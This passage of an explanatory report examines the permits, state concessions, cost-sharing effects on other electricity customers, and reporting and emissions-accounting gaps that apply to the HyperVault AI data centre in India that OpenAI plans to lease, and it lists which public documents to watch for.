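Amazon could give residents in Thane a specific figure because its permit stated how much water it was allowed to take. HyperVault will also have to state its needs to several authorities before it opens a data centre. Some of the documents from this process will be public, and they should contain numbers that TCS has left out of its announcements.

### Who approves the power and water

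The table lists the main approvals in roughly the order a developer would seek them, though some overlap.

| Approval | Who decides | What the applicant states | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental clearance | State Environment Impact Assessment Authority (SEIAA) | Built-up area, power demand, daily water use and source, generators | Yes, on PARIVESH, the government's clearance website |
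| Grid connection | State power companies, or the national transmission utility | Load, voltage, location, starting date | Good for national applications, patchy for state ones |
| Water allocation | City water board, irrigation department or industrial agency | Daily volume, source, purpose | Sometimes a government order; otherwise a right-to-information request |
| Groundwater permission | Central Ground Water Authority, or a state department | Number of wells, daily volume | Varies by state |
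| Generator consent | State pollution control board | Number, size and fuel of generators, chimney heights | Varies by state |

The environmental clearance is the most useful of these to outsiders. In August 2026 the junior environment minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told Parliament that AI data centres do not need one "per se", according to ThePrint's *AI data centres do not need environment clearance, Centre tells Parliament*. They need it only as large buildings, starting at 20,000 square metres of built-up area. A higher category, for townships and area development, starts at 150,000 square metres of built-up area or 50 hectares of land.

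Projects in the higher category, B1, need an environmental impact assessment, while those in the lower category, B2, do not. Assam SEIAA, for example, put a hospital redevelopment in B1 in 2026. The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre* describes public consultation as mandatory for B1 projects, but the 2006 rules exempt buildings and townships. If HyperVault's project were placed in B1, its neighbours would therefore get a longer report but no public hearing.

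HyperVault could avoid the higher clearance category, B1, by applying for one phase at a time. Two of the parks that Adani is building for Google near Visakhapatnam have about 149,000 square metres each, just under the B1 limit, and together need 1,626 MW. At the same power per square metre, OpenAI's first phase of 130 MW would take about 24,000 square metres, just above the size at which clearance is required. A single application for a full gigawatt of IT load would cover about 238,000 square metres and count as B1.

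Land area might not determine how the sites are classified for permits either. Andhra Pradesh processed two of the three Google–Adani sites as ordinary buildings, although the three average about 81 hectares. HyperVault's Hyderabad site covers 107 hectares, and the reported Anakapalli site covers 81.

Environmental clearance is required before construction. Hindustan Times' *How India's law on retrospective environmental clearances evolved* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court affirmed in July that an executive order cannot bypass this rule. Approval can come within months or even days. Nxtra, the data centre company of the telecoms group Airtel, applied to expand a site in Navi Mumbai on 7 August 2025 and received clearance on 21 November, according to Maharashtra SEIAA (2025). Clearance for the two Google–Adani parks took nine days. An application from HyperVault might therefore appear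 only weeks before work starts.

Nobody has reported such an application. The developer in Hyderabad is HyperVault AI Data Center Limited, according to w.media's *HyperVault secures 264 acres for 1GW AI data center campus in Hyderabad* (2026), so that is the company to look for. PARIVESH could hold an application that the press has missed, or one under another name. Searching by village is safer than searching by brand. Google's name, for example, is not on the Visakhapatnam applications, because Adani set up a separate company for each park.

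The clearance papers for the two Google–Adani parks give a water requirement of 0.5 MLD, of which 0.446 MLD is fresh. Cooling towers for 1,626 MW would need about 78 MLD, so the parks can't be using them for more than a tiny part of the load. This supports Google's statement that it chose air cooling, and suggests that the state's much larger water estimate for the area is too high. The papers also list more than 350 diesel generators with a total capacity of 971.5 MW.

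To connect to the grid, HyperVault would apply to the state's distribution and transmission companies, which study whether nearby lines and substations can carry the load. Users of 50 MW or more can also apply to connect directly to the interstate network. The national utility publishes those applications, so outsiders could follow this process more easily.

The body that allocates water depends on the source. In Hyderabad it would probably be the city's water board or the state's industrial agency, and at Anakapalli the irrigation department. A project with clearance still needs this allocation, because an assessment authority can approve a project on the basis of a promised supply that arrives late.

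HyperVault needs groundwater permission only if it drills wells. NDTV's *In Parliament, Centre Lists Water Usage, Environmental Norms For Data Centres* reports that data centres must follow national guidelines issued in 2020 and updated in 2023. Applicants in Maharashtra generally apply to the central authority, while Telangana and Andhra Pradesh run their own systems.

The pollution board gives its consent in two stages, one before construction and one before operation. The first phase would need 47 generators plus spares if each had a capacity of about 2.8 MW, the average at the Google–Adani parks. Storing enough diesel for a long outage also requires a licence from the national explosives safety agency.

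### What the states offer

Indian states compete for data centres partly by offering them cheaper electricity and water. TCS has not disclosed any such concessions for HyperVault, but it might receive them.

Andhra Pradesh has offered the most generous incentives. Google and Reliance both receive a discount of Rs 1 per kWh of electricity for 15 years. Google's project also gets subsidised water for ten years and a 25% discount on land, according to a critical column in Down To Earth. The India Forum puts the state's incentives at Rs 22,000 crore for Google and Adani and Rs 19,000 crore for Reliance. The electricity discount accounts for up to Rs 3,114 crore of Reliance's total. At the reference case's rate of electricity use, the discount on one gigawatt of capacity would reach that amount in under three and a half years, so the state has either capped the discount or expects Reliance to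 fill its site slowly. Andhra Pradesh has also reserved industrial water from the Polavaram dam for data centres.

As described earlier, Telangana offers electricity at the cost of generation, protection from planned power cuts, and treated sewage for cooling. Maharashtra's 2023 IT policy exempts data centres from electricity duty, a state tax on power bills. There is no known water reservation for data centres at Pune.

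Other states waive the charges for carrying power over the grid. This most benefits companies that buy from distant solar and wind farms, so it could help HyperVault buy cleaner power, whereas a discount on ordinary grid power makes dirtier power cheaper. HyperVault plans to earn a margin on electricity, so it might keep part of any concession instead of passing it to OpenAI.

### How a concession reaches other bills

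In the reference case, a discount of Rs 1 per kWh on the first phase's electricity would cost Rs 91 crore a year. Taxpayers would bear this cost if the state budget funds the discount, while other electricity customers would bear it if the distribution company takes the loss and the regulator lets it raise tariffs.

If those customers buy 80 billion kWh a year, very roughly the amount sold in Andhra Pradesh, spreading Rs 91 crore across them would add 1.1 paise (Rs 0.011) per kWh. A household that uses 200 kWh a month would pay Rs 27 more a year. For the full gigawatt, the increase would be Rs 273 a year.

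Even with a discount, other customers' bills could fall if the data centre pays more than the extra cost of serving it, because the surplus helps to pay for the existing grid. Electricity sold "at the cost of generation" is less likely to leave a surplus, because that price excludes the cost of the wires.

New lines carry a different risk. Suppose a utility spends Rs 1,000 crore on a substation and lines for 1,300 MW, then pays Rs 120 crore a year in interest, upkeep and repayment. The table shows who covers that yearly cost if the data centre's share depends on how much of the capacity it uses.

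| Arrangement | Data centre pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves and uses 1,300 MW | Rs 120 crore | nothing |
| Reserves 1,300 MW, uses 130 MW, no minimum payment | Rs 12 crore | Rs 108 crore |
| Reserves 1,300 MW, uses 130 MW, pays for at least 80% | Rs 96 crore | Rs 24 crore |
| Reserves and uses only 130 MW, but the utility builds for 1,300 MW | Rs 12 crore | Rs 108 crore |

Indian tariffs for large users commonly include a minimum payment of around 80% of the reserved load, so the third row is closer to normal practice than the second. The fourth row matters most at a HyperVault site, because OpenAI is not known to have committed to the full gigawatt. If a utility builds for the gigawatt while HyperVault reserves power for only the first phase, the minimum payment gives other customers almost no protection. A deposit or bank guarantee for the unused part would protect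 them, even if OpenAI left early.

Exempting a data centre from power cuts also leaves other users to absorb the whole shortage. If Telangana had to cut 1,000 MW at its 2026 peak with a full gigawatt campus running, exempting the campus would raise other users' cuts from 5.5% to 5.9% of their demand.

Ireland is usually cited as a warning about how data centres can raise household electricity bills. The India Forum reports that data centres use 22% of the country's electricity and added a cumulative €360 to the average household's bills between 2015 and 2023, as the grid resorted to costlier gas. Data centres use a much smaller share of India's electricity, so a national increase of that size is unlikely soon, but the increase in a single state could be closer to Ireland's.

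### What Europe and India make operators report

The European reporting duty that Stan describes starts at 500 kilowatts, and OpenAI's first phase would be 200 times that threshold. Operators report their energy use, total water use and drinking water use every year, but the public database gives only totals by country, not figures for each site.

India has no single equivalent as of December 2026, but several general laws cover parts of the same ground.

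| Rule | Electricity | Water | Published for each site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data centre reporting | Yes | Yes | No, mostly totals |
| Indian environmental statement, yearly | No | Yes, with cooling listed separately | Not routinely |
| Indian Energy Conservation Act, yearly | Yes, for industries the government names | No | No |
| Indian listed companies' sustainability report, yearly | Yes | Yes | No, company totals |
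| Reports on clearance conditions, twice a year | Depends on the conditions | Depends on the conditions | Yes |

Under the Environment (Protection) Rules of 1986, a business that needs a pollution consent must file an environmental statement with the state board each September, reporting how much water it used in the previous financial year. A data centre with diesel generators needs that consent, so HyperVault should have to file. In BOOM's *In India, A Data Centre Can Be Built Without Any Environmental Assessment*, the lawyer Yashasvi Rathore says India has no mandatory reporting of water use. This is slightly overstated, though a statement that sits unread at a pollution board does little to inform the public.

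Under the Energy Conservation Act, the government can name groups of "designated consumers", which must then report their energy use and may have to meet efficiency targets. The Act's list of eligible industries includes commercial buildings, so the government could add data centres without a new law. It is not known to have done so. Where states have adopted it, the Act's building code sets efficiency standards for a building's design, but it does not require yearly reporting of electricity use. The IT ministry's guidelines on PUE are only advice, according to Rathore.

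Rathore also says that no binding rule makes data centres use renewable power. Whether one applies depends on how they buy their power. State regulators set a minimum renewable share for large users that buy through open access or own captive plants. The national path for this share rises to about 43% by 2029–30. If HyperVault buys all its power from the local distributor, the distributor has to meet the requirement instead.

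India's market regulator also requires the 1,000 largest listed companies, including TCS, to publish a sustainability report. The report must give total energy use, water withdrawn by source, and emissions from the company's own fuel and purchased electricity. TCS can prepare it for the parent company alone, which would leave out HyperVault, or for the whole group. In a group report, the first phase's 911 GWh would probably stand out against the electricity used in TCS's offices, but readers would have to work out the site's share themselves.

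Reports on clearance conditions are the most accessible record of individual sites. A Navi Mumbai data centre filed one on PARIVESH for October to March (CapitaLand, 2024), and Digital Edge published another, *Monitoring the Implementation of Environmental Safeguards* (2025), on its own website. However, if the clearance sets no limit on water, the developer can comply with every condition without revealing how much it used.

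### OpenAI's promises and whether they reach India

OpenAI's promises for its American sites would address several of these concerns. *Stargate Community* (2026), published in January, commits the company to "paying our own way on energy", so that its operations do not raise local electricity prices. OpenAI says it will fund the generation and grid upgrades its load requires and prioritise closed-loop or low-water cooling. It quotes the mayor of Abilene, Texas, who said the site there would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted at the time that many details were unclear.

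The document promises a local plan for "every Stargate site". OpenAI presented the HyperVault deal as part of Stargate, so the promise, read literally, would cover India. But every site named in the document is in the United States, and OpenAI has not published a plan for an Indian one. The promise is better understood as a standard Indian officials could ask OpenAI to meet than as a commitment it has already made in India.

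Leasing the capacity should not exempt OpenAI from these requirements. OpenAI counts several partner-owned sites among its American campuses. In Wisconsin, its partners Oracle and Vantage are covering the full cost of the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate designed to protect other customers. This rate is similar to the minimum payment described above.

In a letter to the governor of Texas on 7 August, OpenAI (2026) made a later, narrower promise that "OpenAI-developed projects" would not shift infrastructure costs onto households or small businesses. This wording would probably exclude the Indian capacity, because HyperVault is developing it. OpenAI also offered Texas timely information on electricity and water use, but has made no comparable offer to Telangana or Andhra Pradesh.

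An Indian concession could also conflict with the January promise. If HyperVault accepted a discount that other customers had to fund, OpenAI's load would raise those customers' bills, even if OpenAI never asked for the discount.

### Who counts the electricity

HyperVault is expected to buy the power, while OpenAI decides how much the computers use. Each could reasonably argue that part of the electricity belongs in the other's accounts.

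Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for corporate emissions, a company counts the electricity used in operations it controls. Emissions from other parts of its business, including many leased buildings, go into a separate category called Scope 3, which companies often report late or not at all. In the reference case, the first phase uses 911 GWh a year, with 701 GWh going to the computers and 210 GWh to cooling and losses. TCS could report only the 210 GWh on the grounds that OpenAI controls the computers, while OpenAI could report nothing on the grounds that HyperVault runs the building. The computers' 701 GWh would then be missing from both companies' main totals, without either company necessarily breaking the standard.

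Indian rules would not close this gap, because Scope 3 reporting is largely voluntary for listed companies and OpenAI is not listed in India. California's 2023 climate disclosure law aims to make companies of OpenAI's size report Scope 3 emissions, but as company-wide totals rather than for each building.

Water use is simpler to report. HyperVault would hold the connection and the meter, so it has no good reason to omit the water from its reports. OpenAI could still leave that water out of its own figures while describing its operations as low-water.

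The lease could prevent both problems by requiring HyperVault to publish the site's total electricity, IT electricity and water use each year, and requiring each company to state how much of each total it had counted.

### Whether the scrutiny is adequate

Officials say the existing process is enough. In April 2026 the environment minister told Parliament that expert committees appraise large buildings in detail before granting clearance, according to Down To Earth's *As told to Parliament* (2026). In August the minister said these appraisals consider freshwater availability and plans for reusing wastewater. The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres* reports that the government has no plans for a separate category, though a working group is examining energy and water use.

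Rathore argues that the process covers dust, drainage and landscaping but not decades of electricity and water use. A coal plant with a comparable energy demand would face national appraisal and a public hearing. Divij Joshi of ODI Global told Krishnan that India's few environmental regulations may attract companies more than its tax break does.

The clearances largely support Rathore. Nxtra's clearance has seven specific conditions, including planting trees and avoiding single-use plastic. One requires it to "maximize use of renewable energy" but sets no minimum share, and none limits electricity or water use. The expert committee discussed the Google–Adani parks' applications the day after they arrived. E. A. S. Sarma, a retired senior civil servant, told The News Minute that this left too little time for a meaningful appraisal.

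*NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance* (Thyagarajan, 2026) reports that a former city councillor has appealed to the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, against the June clearance for the third Google–Adani park, a 512 MW project. The former councillor argues that the project needed national appraisal because a wildlife sanctuary is 750 metres away, and that officials did not adequately consider electricity and water. In October the tribunal asked the national government to respond. A ruling against the clearance could make states more careful with HyperVault's applications, particularly at Anakapalli.

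Some criticism claims more than the documents support. Counterview's *Scientists flag ‘serious omissions’ in Telangana data centre environmental clearances* (2026) describes a complaint about a 278 MW project at Peddavedu that reported using 0.3 million litres of water a day, nearly all of it for greenery. The group behind the complaint, Scientists for People, said the project could not remove that much heat with almost no cooling water unless it used dry cooling or the developer had withheld data. Dry cooling is an ordinary option, so the low figure is not suspicious in itself. But the group also says the papers did not disclose the cooling method. That is a serious omission because dry cooling changes the electricity demand, the noise and the heat around the site, and officials can't assess those effects without knowing the design.

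The government could fix much of this without creating a new category. It could require every data centre application to state the cooling method, the highest daily water use and the expected yearly electricity use, and require the operator to report the same details once the centre opens.

### Which documents to look for, and when

The figures in the table are for OpenAI's first 100 MW in the reference case.

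| Stage | Document | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Clearance application and committee minutes | Cooling method; water of about 5–6 MLD for towers or under 0.5 MLD for dry cooling; whether the application covers one phase or the whole campus |
| Before construction | Clearance letter and pollution board's first consent | Any limit on water; around 50 generators |
| When the state approves the investment | Government order on incentives | Size and length of each discount, and who funds it |
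| Before the utility builds new lines | Grid connection approval | About 130 MW; the minimum payment and deposit if the lines are larger |
| Before cooling equipment is ordered | Water allocation, and groundwater permission if there are wells | Source, daily maximum, and supply in a drought |
| Before opening | Pollution board's consent to operate | Whether generators and water use match the application |
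| Every June and December | Report on clearance conditions | Actual water use, if the conditions require it |
| After the first full year | Environmental statement and TCS sustainability report | Cooling water; whether TCS includes HyperVault and the electricity OpenAI uses |
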